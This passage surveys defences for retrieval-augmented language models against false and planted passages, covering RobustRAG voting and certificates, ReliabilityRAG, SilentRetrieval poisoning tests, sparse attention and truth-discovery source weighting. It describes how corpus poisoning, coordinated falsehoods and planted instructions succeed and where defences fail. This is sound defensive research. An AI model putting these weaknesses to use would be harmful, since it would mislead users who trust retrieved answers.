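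A missing date can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of two guidelines on vitamin D, one from 2010 recommending 400 IU (international units) and one from 2020 recommending 600 to 800 IU. Each can be an accurate report of the advice in its year. Their system sorts conflicts into factual, temporal and opinion types. It picks the most credible source for a factual conflict, prefers the latest source for a temporal one, and presents all sides of a difference of opinion. When they removed the sorting and treated every conflict as factual, correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. The sorting is itself unreliable, with the right category for only 74.3% of pairs. (Some questions have several valid answers, and there a disagreement need not mean that any source is wrong.)

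*AutoVerifier* looks for the reason behind each contradiction. Du and colleagues tried it on a paper claiming that a quantum computer solved certain problems faster than ordinary computers. Independent groups disputed this, partly because they defined "runtime" differently. The paper reported quantum runtimes of 0.2 to 2.2 seconds but left out about 2 seconds spent preparing the program for the machine, whereas its critics timed the whole process. Other parts of the dispute were real disagreements, since the claimed advantage also disappeared against stronger conventional programs. This is one case study, and Du and colleagues did not measure how often the system finds the right reason.

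### When opposite statements seem to agree

Word overlap is a poor test of agreement because a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* gives the pair "Zully donated her kidney" and "Zully never donated her kidney". The second contains every word of the first. A program that extracts (Zully, donated, kidney) from both wrongly counts the denial as support for the claim.

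Cordon-MAS's rule for objects has this weakness too. Suppose one document says that a factory opened on "14 March 2009 in Leeds" and another says "14 March 2011 in Leeds". The objects share four of six distinct words, or 0.67, so the rule as written counts the documents as agreeing. But "2009" and "March 2009" share one of two words, which is not more than half, so two compatible dates fail the test. A program that parsed the dates before comparing them would get both cases right.

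MIRAGE uses overlap only to choose pairs. The NLI model then labels them, and it can detect a "never" or a changed year. Two people checked 150 of the labelled pairs, and the labels matched their combined judgment for about 91%. Most of the errors were pairs wrongly labelled as supporting. The rates that Eletter and colleagues report imply that the annotators saw no support in 35 pairs and that the model had labelled 10 of those as supporting. This kind of error is the most harmful for a system that counts supporting passages.

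Citations can also create false agreement. If a page states a claim and cites a study for it, a program may count the study as support without checking what the study says. *AutoVerifier* retrieves the cited source, extracts its claims and checks whether they support the citing page. Even if they do, the claim may have a single origin shared by the page and the study.

### Passages that agree and are all false

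Even if every label is correct, the program has compared the passages only with each other. The Wikipedia paper counts a fact as inconsistent if something else in the collection refutes it, and as consistent otherwise. By that definition, Germain's ranking was consistent on the day he published it, because nobody had written anything to refute it.

The tests of MIRAGE were favourable to it because GPT-4o-mini introduced errors into each passage separately, so the false passages were unlikely to agree. If an attacker had put the same wrong date in all of them, even a perfect NLI model would have marked them as supporting each other. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that their system may rate a coordinated falsehood as trustworthy. Yu and colleagues tested their own system against such an attack, using false documents written to support each other, and 70.3% of the false claims passed the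 agreement check.

The value of agreement depends on how each source got its information, which an entailment label does not show.

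## Answering from each passage alone and taking a vote

A program that can tell which answers match can take a vote. It asks the model the question once for each passage, in separate calls, and then compares the answers. The calls are separate because a model that reads all the passages in one prompt gives only one answer.

Suppose that a search for when Marta Lind founded Calder Optical Instruments, the invented company from the previous section, returns ten passages, one of them false. In an ordinary prompt, the model reads all ten together, and the false passage can outweigh the other nine if the model happens to favor its wording or position. When the model answers from each passage in a separate call, the false passage can affect only one of the ten votes, however persuasive it is.

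### How RobustRAG counts answers

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method in a system called RobustRAG. RobustRAG splits the retrieved passages into groups of adjacent passages in the search ranking, with one passage per group by default. The model answers from each group separately, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. Larger groups give the model more information for each answer but leave fewer votes. With ten passages grouped in pairs, one false passage corrupts one of the five answers, and putting all ten in one group makes the method the same as ordinary RAG.

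Multiple-choice answers are easy to count. Free text is harder, because "2009" and "Marta Lind founded it in 2009" are different strings. RobustRAG has two ways to deal with this. The keyword method works as follows:

1. A program extracts the keywords from each answer, mainly names, numbers, nouns and adjectives, along with phrases made of adjacent keywords.
2. It counts each keyword at most once per answer, so a passage gains nothing by repeating itself.
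3. It discards keywords with a count below a threshold.
4. The model answers the question again from an alphabetical list of the remaining keywords, without the passages.

The threshold depends on n, the number of answers other than "I don't know":

threshold = min(α × n, β)

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If six passages give 2009, one gives 2011 and three give nothing, n is 7 and the threshold is 1.4, so only 2009 stays on the list. But with ten passages the threshold can't exceed 2, so two false passages that agree are enough to put a false year on the list. The list doesn't include the counts, so the model has to choose between the two years without knowing how many passages supported each. A higher threshold prevents this, but it also removes more true keywords.

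The program lowers the threshold when few passages yield an answer, because otherwise it might discard every keyword. If only one passage yields an answer, the threshold is 0.2 and the program keeps all of that passage's keywords, so a lone page such as Germain's determines the final answer.

The other method takes a vote on each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. A model writes one token at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. RobustRAG computes these probabilities separately for each passage, adds them up, and picks the token with the highest total. A false passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the top two totals are too close, RobustRAG uses the token the model would have written without any passages. This method suits long answers better, since a list of keywords loses much of their content, but it needs the model's probabilities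 at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not try it on GPT-3.5 because it would have taken too many calls to OpenAI's interface.

### What a certificate guarantees

A test of a defence covers only the attacks that someone has tried. A certificate is a proof that the system will answer a particular question correctly no matter what an attacker writes in a given number of passages, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

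In the earlier example of ten passages, six support the true year, 2009, one supports 2011 because of an honest mistake, and three contain no answer. An attacker who can replace passages does the most damage by replacing those that support 2009 with ones that support 2011, because each replacement removes a vote for 2009 and adds one for 2011.

| True passages replaced | Votes for 2009 | Votes for 2011 |
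|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |

Because the lead shrinks by two each time, the true answer is safe as long as

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2 × number of replaced passages

A lead of five votes is enough to certify the answer against two replaced passages but not against three. The wording of the replacements doesn't matter, because each passage gets only one vote.

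Most attackers can publish their own pages but can't rewrite other people's. Each planted page that reaches the top ten pushes out the lowest-ranked passage. If the three passages without an answer rank last, three planted pages push them out and the true answer still wins 6 to 4. If three of the true passages rank last, the true answer loses 4 to 3, as before. Xiang and colleagues assume planted pages in their main results. When they let the attacker replace any one passage instead, the share of multiple-choice questions they could certify for Mistral 7B, a small open model, fell from 71% to 59%.

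Certifying the keyword method takes more work. Suppose one planted page has pushed out a passage without an answer. If the planted page answers the question, there are eight answers and the threshold is 1.6. "2009" has six votes, so it is always on the list. A year that appears only on the planted page gets one vote, which is too few. "2011" gets on the list only if the planted page repeats it. The attacker can therefore produce only two lists, "2009" alone or "2009" with "2011". The certification program gives each list to the model and certifies the question if the model answers correctly both times. Each additional borderline keyword doubles the number of lists, and if there are more than 15 such keywords, the program stops and treats the question as uncertified.

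For the token method, the leading token must be ahead by more than the attacker's passages could add to a rival's total. The program checks this at each step. If the attacker could force the model to fall back on its own knowledge, the program follows both possible continuations.

These calculations need the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean, so researchers can do them on a benchmark but an operator cannot for a live question. A live system can report that an answer won by six votes to one, but the operator would have to know how many passages could be false to turn that lead into a guarantee.

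A certificate also counts passages rather than origins. Suppose four of the six true passages reprint one agency report. If the agency mistakenly gives the year as 2011, all four votes change and 2011 wins five to two. A certificate against two false passages does not cover this case, even though the four errors come from one origin.

### Certified and ordinary accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of several sets, with ten passages per question from Google Search. RealtimeQA has news questions in multiple-choice and free-text versions, and Natural Questions has general factual ones. The tests also included writing 50 short biographies, which a language model scored from 0 to 100. RobustRAG used a plain vote for multiple choice and keywords for the rest. The table gives percentages of correct answers, or scores for the biographies. The certified columns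 give the guaranteed minimum when one of the ten passages is planted.

| Task | Llama 2 7B, ordinary RAG | Llama 2 7B, RobustRAG | Llama 2 7B, certified | GPT-3.5, ordinary RAG | GPT-3.5, RobustRAG | GPT-3.5, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 69.6 |
| RealtimeQA, free text | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 | 65.4 | 56.4 | 37.8 |
| Natural Questions | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 | 58.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
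| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 |

Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero, since one passage may be enough to change any answer. The voting system reduced Llama 2's accuracy only slightly on short answers, but it reduced GPT-3.5's by nine points on free-text news questions. Both models lost much more accuracy on biographies. For Mistral 7B, the token method lowered accuracy on the news questions by seven points. Grouping the passages in threes removed that loss but somewhat lowered certified accuracy.

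The certified figures are lower bounds, and the system can do much better against an actual attack. When Xiang and colleagues planted one passage with a false statement in the free-text news questions, ordinary RAG with Llama 2 gave the attacker's answer 76% of the time and the right answer 9%. With the keyword vote, these figures were 11% and 64%. Only 34% of the questions had a certificate, so the system often resisted this attack without proof that it would resist another.

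With more false passages, the guarantee weakens. For Mistral 7B, over half of the multiple-choice questions still had a certificate against three planted pages in ten. The keyword method had none against five, because true answers can't outnumber false ones once an attacker holds half of the passages. (What attackers do with most of the votes is the subject of a later section.)

### ReliabilityRAG's largest consistent set

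A keyword list is a poor basis for a biography. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, who include three of RobustRAG's developers, therefore use the separate answers only to decide which passages to keep. Their system works in four steps:

1. The model answers from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that yield "I don't know".
2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers. If it gives a probability of at least 50% that two answers contradict each other, the system links their passages in a graph.
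3. The system finds the largest set of passages with no link between any two of them.
4. The model answers the question from the full text of those passages, all in one prompt.

In the Calder example, the six passages that say 2009 form the largest set, so the system drops the one that says 2011. A computer can find this set in milliseconds by checking every subset, since ten passages have only 1,024 subsets and twenty have about a million.

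Search rank matters only when two sets are equally large. The system then chooses the set with the best-ranked passage, moving down the ranking if both sets contain that passage. Suppose results 1, 4 and 6 give 2009 and results 2, 3 and 5 give 2011. The system picks 2009 because that set includes the first result, although the other set ranks slightly higher on average. A set of three low-ranked passages still beats a set containing only the top two.

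Shen and colleagues compared the two systems using ten passages per question. The table shows their results with GPT-4o-mini when one passage, ranked either first or last, contained a false statement. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for the biographies, which are scored out of 100. RobustRAG used keywords.

| Task and position of the false passage | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
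|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, none | 77 | 71 | 76 |
| RealtimeQA, first | 45 | 67 | 70 |
| RealtimeQA, tenth | 55 | 68 | 76 |
| Natural Questions, none | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| Natural Questions, first | 58.6 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| Natural Questions, tenth | 63.6 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| Biographies, none | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, first | 75.2 | 60.9 | 79.3 |
| Biographies, tenth | 72.9 | 64.8 | 79.9 |

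ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy when all the passages were clean, and it came first in every row with a false passage. RobustRAG's results are more mixed. On Natural Questions, it was no more accurate than ordinary RAG even under attack, because voting on keywords lost about as many correct answers as the false passage did without the defense. RealtimeQA had only 100 questions, compared with 500 for Natural Questions, so a three-point gap on RealtimeQA could be chance.

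Both systems had a clearer advantage against planted instructions, which tell the model what to answer rather than make a false claim. With one such passage ranked tenth, ordinary RAG's biography score fell from 81.0 to 9.8, while ReliabilityRAG scored 79.0 and RobustRAG scored 61.4.

### What ReliabilityRAG's guarantee assumes

If the NLI model never made a mistake and fewer than half of the passages were false, the largest consistent set would be exactly the honest passages. Shen and colleagues also prove a result for an imperfect NLI model. Let m be the number of honest passages, ε₁ the chance that the model wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the chance that it misses one between an honest answer and a false one. At most a fifth of the passages may be false, and the errors must satisfy

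ε₁ < μ / m

ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ) × e × m)

where μ is a constant between 0 and ½, δ is one between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. The probability that the chosen set contains no false passage then approaches 1 exponentially as the number of passages grows.

For the guarantee to hold with eight honest passages, μ at 0.25 and δ close to zero, the NLI model can miss up to about 23% of the real contradictions but can raise a false alarm on only 3% of the honest pairs. With 40 honest passages, the limit on false alarms is 0.6%. The guarantee gets stronger with more passages only if the NLI model is also more accurate. It allows the fewest errors on true passages that seem to contradict each other, such as one that dates Calder to its founding and another that dates it to its incorporation.

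The proof also assumes that the NLI model's errors are independent from pair to pair. That seems unlikely, since honest passages tend to give similar answers, and a model that fails to see that a false answer contradicts one of them will probably fail with the rest. Simulations by Shen and colleagues, which also treated errors as independent, suggest that the method can work beyond the proof's other limits. When the model wrongly found a contradiction in 5% of honest pairs and missed one in 20 to 40% of false pairs, a false passage almost never entered a largest set until about three of ten passages, or seven of twenty, were false.

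In another experiment, the researchers reversed the NLI model's verdicts at random. With half of them reversed, the verdicts carried no information, but Mistral 7B still answered 51 to 55% of the news questions correctly when one passage contained planted instructions. Ordinary RAG answered 12 to 49% correctly, depending on that passage's position. Some of the protection therefore comes from something other than detecting contradictions, perhaps just from giving the model fewer passages.

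ReliabilityRAG's guarantee covers the choice of passages, whereas RobustRAG's certificate covers the final answer. ReliabilityRAG puts the chosen passages together in one prompt, so any false one among them can again influence how the model uses the others.

### Search rank as evidence

A search can return 50 or more passages, too many to check every subset, so Shen and colleagues use random samples in such cases. The system draws 20 pairs of passages, gets an answer from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set among the answers. The chance of drawing a passage falls by 10% with each step down the ranking, so the first result makes up about 10% of the draws and the fiftieth about 0.06%. A false page in fiftieth place has roughly a 2% chance of appearing in any of the 20 pairs.

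This protects well against low-ranked false pages but much less against one ranked first. In a test of Mistral 7B on news questions with planted instructions, the system's final selection included the false document for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first, 12.3% when it ranked twenty-fifth and 0.8% when it ranked last. The attack success rate was about 22% when the document ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. RobustRAG had the lower attack success rate when the false document ranked first.

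The theory predicts better results. Shen and colleagues calculate that if false documents have 10% of the weight, each pair is free of them with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and the chance that fewer than half of the 20 pairs are clean is at most 2.1%. One reason for the difference is that many true documents don't answer the question. When the system discards the pairs that yield "I don't know", the false document's share of the remaining votes goes up. A pair with one true and one false document can also produce the right answer and join the largest set, which then includes the false document.

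Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because an attacker can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues trust it, arguing that search engines have spent over two decades making manipulation difficult, so the first place is the hardest for an attacker to reach. This is plausible for a query such as the best-selling sedan in the United States, where many established sites compete, but much less so for hot-dog-eating journalists, where Germain had no competition. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a model had also reordered the search results by how well they matched the question. The ranking they tested therefore mostly measured relevance, and a page written for that exact question is highly relevant.

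### How one false document can still win

In one test, a single false document among ten often won the vote, although it should almost always lose when each passage has one vote. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026), who developed neither system, tested several defences against an attack that plants one document for each targeted question. One was a simple version of isolation inspired by RobustRAG. The model answers from each passage alone, a program groups answers with similar meanings, and the largest group wins. The test used 3,452 questions from Natural Questions and an older small model, Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 judged whether each final answer endorsed the attacker's claim.

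| Defence | Attack success rate | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 1× |
| Isolation and vote, 5 passages | 38.2% | 5× |
| Isolation and vote, 10 passages | 31.4% | 10× |
| Isolation with better retrieval, 5 passages | 25.6% | 6× |
| Isolation with better retrieval, 10 passages | 21.3% | 11× |

To improve retrieval, the system combined two search methods and had a second model reorder the results, which kept more of the planted documents out of the top-k. Without isolation, these two measures lowered the attack success rate to 41.5%.

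Before the retrieval changes, the planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of questions. If the attack succeeded only on those questions, the planted document's answer won the ten-passage vote on about 37% of them, although the document supplied only one of the ten votes.

The likely explanation is that most of the other passages do not contain an answer and so add no vote. Shen and colleagues found that the correct answer appeared word for word in an average of 26% of the documents Google returned for RealtimeQA questions, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Ten passages therefore often yield two or three true votes, not the six in the Calder example, and for some questions they yield one or none. If the program also fails to match two true answers that are worded differently, it counts them separately. Qian searched Wikipedia passages instead of the web, so the share with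 the correct answer may have been different, but one false vote can win in any collection where few passages answer the question.

The shortage of true votes also affects how to interpret the tests with several false documents. In one test, Shen and colleagues corrupted the four lowest-ranked of ten passages. ReliabilityRAG still answered about 52% of the news questions correctly, compared with about 26% for RobustRAG. To have enough correct votes, they had first replaced every passage that lacked the answer with a reworded version of one that contained it, so many of the correct votes came from copies. The experiment fairly compares how the two systems handle a given number of true and false passages, but real searches would seldom return so many true ones, and even when they did, the passages might share an origin.

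A system could abstain whenever the winning answer has only one or two votes. This would have blocked many of the attacks Qian tested, but it would also discard many correct answers. A system could also give extra votes to sources that have been right more often in the past, which the next section covers.

### Separating passages inside one call

Passages can also be isolated from one another within a single call. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) keeps all the passages in one prompt but blocks attention between them. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier tokens to build its internal representation of each token. Without the block, the representation of a true passage can depend on a false one that precedes it. With the block, the representation of a token in a passage can depend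 only on the instructions and the earlier part of that passage.

The question and the answer still have access to every passage. A false passage can no longer alter how the model represents the other passages, but it can influence the answer directly, without the limit that one vote per passage would impose. The method therefore offers weaker protection in principle and has no certificate, but it needs only one call.

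Dekel and colleagues tested this change to attention on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They report that it substantially lowered the attack success rate compared with ordinary attention. Against a single false document, it also did better than two existing defences, one that filters out suspicious passages and one that uses a GPT model to identify them. They did not compare it with RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG. When there was no attack, the change made answers less accurate because the models had been trained with ordinary attention. A short period of additional training restored the accuracy. The method requires control over the model's internals, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface.

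### More calls and lost answers

With ten passages, a voting system makes ten calls and usually one more for the final answer. If the calls run in parallel, the system takes less than eleven times as long as ordinary RAG, since each call handles a single short passage. On one graphics processor, Xiang and colleagues found that their system took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. With the keyword method and four worked examples in each prompt, the time for a news question rose from 0.46 to 1.68 seconds. ReliabilityRAG took 0.61 seconds with ten passages, compared with 0.17 for ordinary RAG, and its sampling version took 1.32 seconds with 50 passages, compared with 0.25. The separate calls took 0.27 seconds with ten passages and 0.38 with 50, while comparing the answers took only 0.03 to 0.04 seconds. Qian's test showed a tenfold slowdown, as one would expect if the calls ran one after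 another.

Running the calls in parallel saves time but may not save money, because every call repeats the instructions and any worked examples, and an operator who pays by the token pays for them each time.

Answering from each passage alone also fails when the answer depends on more than one passage. Suppose a user asks which city the founder of Calder Optical Instruments was born in. One passage names Marta Lind as the founder, and another says that Marta Lind was born in Malmö without mentioning the company. The model needs both to answer. Given either one alone, it should output "I don't know", so the vote has no correct answers to count. ReliabilityRAG has the same problem even though its final prompt can contain several passages, because it drops both of these passages in its first step.

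Grouping passages helps only if the ones needed for the answer are in the same group. If ten passages are split at random into five pairs, two needed passages have a 1 in 9 chance of sharing a pair. Two groups of five raise this to 4 in 9 but leave only two votes, so one false passage can produce a tie. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking questions that need two passages into parts and voting on each separately, first on who founded the company and then on where she was born, but they did not test this. If the first vote picks the wrong founder, the second will be about the wrong person.

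Sun, Liu and Shao (2026), in *CQC-RAG*, keep the passages together and vary the question instead. A model rewrites the question in several ways without changing its meaning. For each version, a ranking program reorders the same pool of documents and the model answers from the top few, quoting its evidence. The system then asks the model how likely each candidate answer is to be valid under every version of the question, and scores it as

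score = average confidence − λ × variance of confidence

where λ sets the size of the penalty for instability. Suppose one answer gets confidences of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.78, and another gets 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50. Both average 0.80, but the second has a variance of 0.045, so it scores lower. The idea is that a correct answer rests on relevant documents and stays convincing however the user phrases the question, while an error caused by an irrelevant document depends on that document happening to rank high.

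Sun and colleagues report that their method gave exactly correct answers on TriviaQA 4.76 percentage points more often than the best earlier method that uses several versions of a question. On MuSiQue, where questions need facts from more than one document, the gain was 9.12 points. The method targets irrelevant documents, not deliberate falsehoods. A false page written for a particular question would probably rank high under every rewording of the question, so the answer taken from that page would also look stable.

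## Weighting sources by their track record

Giving every source an equal vote assumes that all are equally likely to be right. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a search for the height of Mount Everest. The most common figure in the top results was 29,035 feet, but the accepted figure was 29,029, which Wikipedia gave. A system that knew how often each site had been right on such questions could have chosen the minority figure. It would need a number for each source's reliability and a rule for using that number to weight the source's vote.

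### How much a good record should count

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p, whichever answer is true. Its "yes" then multiplies the odds of yes by p / (1 − p), as in the earlier example with p at 0.8, and its "no" divides them by the same number. For sources that err independently, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives a weighted vote:

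log odds of yes = log prior odds + weights of sources saying yes − weights of sources saying no

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The first therefore outweighs five sources of the second kind, whose weights total 2.03, but not six, whose weights total 2.43. The better source is right 54% of the time when five of the weaker sources contradict it and 44% of the time when six do.

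A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, since its answers carry no information. If a source is right less than half the time, its weight is negative, and its "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Using the accuracy itself as the weight would be a mistake, because two sources with an accuracy of 0.6 would then outvote one with an accuracy of 0.9.

Questions with many possible answers need a different formula. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, describe a method called ACCU that uses

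weight = ln(n × p / (1 − p))

where n is the number of wrong answers. With ten wrong answers, the two weights become 4.50 and 2.71, so two of the weaker sources are enough to outvote the better one. This reflects the greater value of agreement when a question has many possible answers, but the formula overrates it if one of the two copied the other.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

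In practice nobody knows p. Truth discovery methods, developed in database research, estimate the accuracy of the sources and the true values together, without labelled answers. They start with equal weights for all sources. They then alternate between accepting the values that high-weight sources support and giving high weights to sources that often provide accepted values, until the estimates stop changing.

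Li and colleagues illustrate this with the birthplaces of six politicians.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

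One iteration with log-odds weights works as follows:

1. An equal vote picks Virginia, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Kenya and New York. Gandhi's birthplace is a three-way tie.
2. On the five decided questions, Source 1 agrees with the winner twice, and Sources 2 and 3 four times each. Their estimated accuracies are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8.
3. The weights are −0.41, 1.39 and 1.39.
4. In the new vote, Hawaii has 1.39 and Kenya has 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, so Hawaii wins.

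The method finds a true answer that only one source gave. But the same arithmetic gives Maryland 1.39 and Virginia 0.98, so it also replaces Washington's correct birthplace, Virginia, with Maryland. Further rounds do not help, because Sources 2 and 3 are each the only one to disagree with the other two exactly once, so their records look the same.

The operator can resolve this by looking up one answer, Gandhi's birthplace, which is Porbandar. The accuracies on all six questions then become 2/6, 5/6 and 4/6, and the weights −0.69, 1.61 and 0.69. Virginia now beats Maryland by 0.92 to 0.69, and Hawaii beats Kenya by 1.61 to 0. All six answers are correct and match those Li and colleagues give for truth discovery. But with ACCU's weight and ten possible wrong answers, Kenya would still win, because the formula assumes that two sources would hardly ever make the same mistake by chance. The rumour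 that Obama was born in Kenya was widespread, so two sources could easily have repeated it.

### When truth discovery beats plain voting

Waguih and Berti-Équille compared 12 truth discovery methods with majority voting. They generated artificial data with 50 sources and 1,000 questions, so that they knew every true answer. When 80% of the sources were always right, voting and nearly all the methods were close to perfect.

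When 80% of the sources were always wrong, the result depended on how many different answers the sources gave. With a few answers per question, most methods were right 10 to 40% of the time, which was worse than guessing. They improved as the number of answers rose, and the best one, SimpleLCA, beat voting. This makes sense because wrong sources that can choose among 20 answers split their votes, while the accurate ones all give the same answer. In a third test, the sources' accuracy ranged from always wrong to always right, following an exponential distribution. No method was reliable in that test, which Waguih and Berti-Équille call bad news because real websites may well vary in this way.

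They also tested the methods on real data. The table shows the percentage of accepted values that were correct, leaving out methods that could not finish.

| Data | Plain voting | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight times and gates | 82.1 | 91.1 | 68.0 |
| Weather | 63.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 |
| City populations | 82.1 | 85.4 | 67.8 |
| Biographical facts | 70.7 | 70.9 | 70.4 |

Only the flight data show a large gain, and an operator who picked the wrong method would usually have lost more than the right one could add. A different method scored highest on each data set. ACCU scored highest on flights but got 52.3% on weather. Its gain on flights probably came from accounting for copying, since a version that ignored copying scored 79.2%, below plain voting. ACCU also took about 120 times as long as voting.

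### RA-RAG

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, applied truth discovery to RAG. Their system, RA-RAG, sorts the document collection by source and gets one answer from each source instead of one from each passage. A website therefore gains no votes by publishing more pages. Before anyone uses the system, it estimates reliability as follows:

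1. It turns statements in the documents into checking queries. A document claiming that 5G networks cause COVID-19 yields "What causes COVID-19?"
2. For each query, the model answers from each source's three most relevant documents, or replies "I don't know".
3. A second model checks that the documents support the answer, and replaces it with "I don't know" if they do not.
4. An NLI model groups answers with the same meaning, and a weighted vote picks a winner. All weights start at 1.
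5. The system computes each source's reliability w, which is the share of its answers, not counting "I don't know", that match the winners. It then updates the weights and repeats the vote until they settle.

The check in step 3 prevents a source from getting credit for answers the model could give without it. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant documents with trivia questions, it still answered 26% of them correctly. The check reduced this to 4%.

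RA-RAG's weight is linear:

v = N × w − 1

N is the number of sources, used here as the largest number of different answers they could give. A source that picked one of N answers at random would have w = 1/N and a weight of zero. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 7.1, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 4.4. A source that is always right has a weight of only 8.0, whereas a log-odds weight grows without limit as p approaches 1.

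When a question comes in, RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable, skips those with no relevant information, and stops once it has four answers. With 1,000 sources, this cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.7, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance gave an accuracy of 68.9%, because a reliable source often has nothing on the subject.

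Hwang and colleagues built test collections with nine sources, each covering about 60% of the questions. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B. The last row uses the true reliabilities as weights.

| Method | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | 7 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
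| Ordinary RAG | 61.2 | 50.3 | 40.9 | 29.4 |
| RobustRAG | 67.6 | 54.0 | 36.8 | 20.1 |
| Equal vote by source | 74.0 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 32.7 |
| RA-RAG | 73.7 | 71.7 | 67.2 | 55.8 |
| True reliabilities | 74.5 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 55.8 |

Weighting adds nothing to an equal vote by source when there is one adversary, but it adds 23 points when there are seven. The estimated weights work as well as the true ones in the seven-adversary case.

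The system can distinguish two honest sources from seven adversaries by majority vote because each adversary picks at random from nine wrong answers. The true answer gets an average of 1.5 votes per question, and each wrong answer gets about 0.4. If the adversaries all gave the same wrong answer, it would get about 3.8 votes, and the estimation would start by favoring the adversaries. The experiment therefore supports RA-RAG against unreliable sources that err independently, but not against sources that coordinate.

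Hwang and colleagues also tried the estimation step on real sources. They collected two politicians' statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and posts from an X account that shares breaking news, and cross-checked each claim against 20 Google News results.

| Source | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 53.9% | 60.6% |
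| X account | 244 | 66.0% | 73.8% |

These estimates are fairly close, but the politicians' claims were easy cases because journalists had already examined them. The system judged 79.5% of the X account's posts correctly, compared with over 93% of each politician's claims. Hwang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on the posts to the shortage of other sources on recent events, and expect the same problem with specialized topics.

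### Rewarding informative agreement

RA-RAG counts every match with the winning answer as a success. A source could therefore look reliable by giving whatever answer is most common. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a score that gives no credit for this. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), needs no history, because it scores the sources on the many claims that bear on a single question:

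1. It splits the retrieved sources at random into two groups. A model summarizes each group and breaks the summary into claims.
2. It judges each source on the claims from the other group, so a source cannot choose the claims that determine its score.
3. A model records whether each source supports, contradicts or does not mention each claim.
4. The system scores the sources, drops those below a threshold, and writes the final summary from the rest.

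The score for a pair of sources is

share of matching stances on the same claim − share of matching stances on different claims

The second term measures how often the two sources would match by habit alone. Suppose one source contradicts every claim and another contradicts 30% of them. They match 30% of the time whether or not the claim is the same, so the score is zero. Now suppose half of the claims are true and both sources judge each one correctly 90% of the time. They match on 82% of shared claims (0.9² + 0.1²) but on only 50% of different claims, which gives a score of 0.32.

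If both sources take a stance on every claim, the expected score is

2 × π × (1 − π) × η₁ × η₂

where π is the share of claims that are true. A source's informativeness, η, is the probability that it supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. A source that misreports what it knows lowers its own η and therefore its score, provided that the other sources' η is positive on average.

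Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, a source cannot do better than to research its subject and report honestly. The proof assumes that the claims are independent, that the other sources are informative on average, and that two sources' stances on a claim are independent given whether the claim is true. Copying violates the last assumption, and they suggest removing near-duplicates first.

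The tests of TTS used about 2,400 questions from Natural Questions and ClashEval, which covers subjects such as news and drugs. Precision is the percentage of claims in the summary that the reference text supports.

| Method | Natural Questions, precision | Natural Questions, correct answers | ClashEval, precision | ClashEval, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 40.8 | 25.1 | 49.3 | 15.6 |
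| Prompt to include only majority claims | 43.4 | 27.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| Summary filtered to majority claims | 50.1 | 38.6 | 63.6 | 38.4 |
| TTS | 76.1 | 72.3 | 86.2 | 77.1 |

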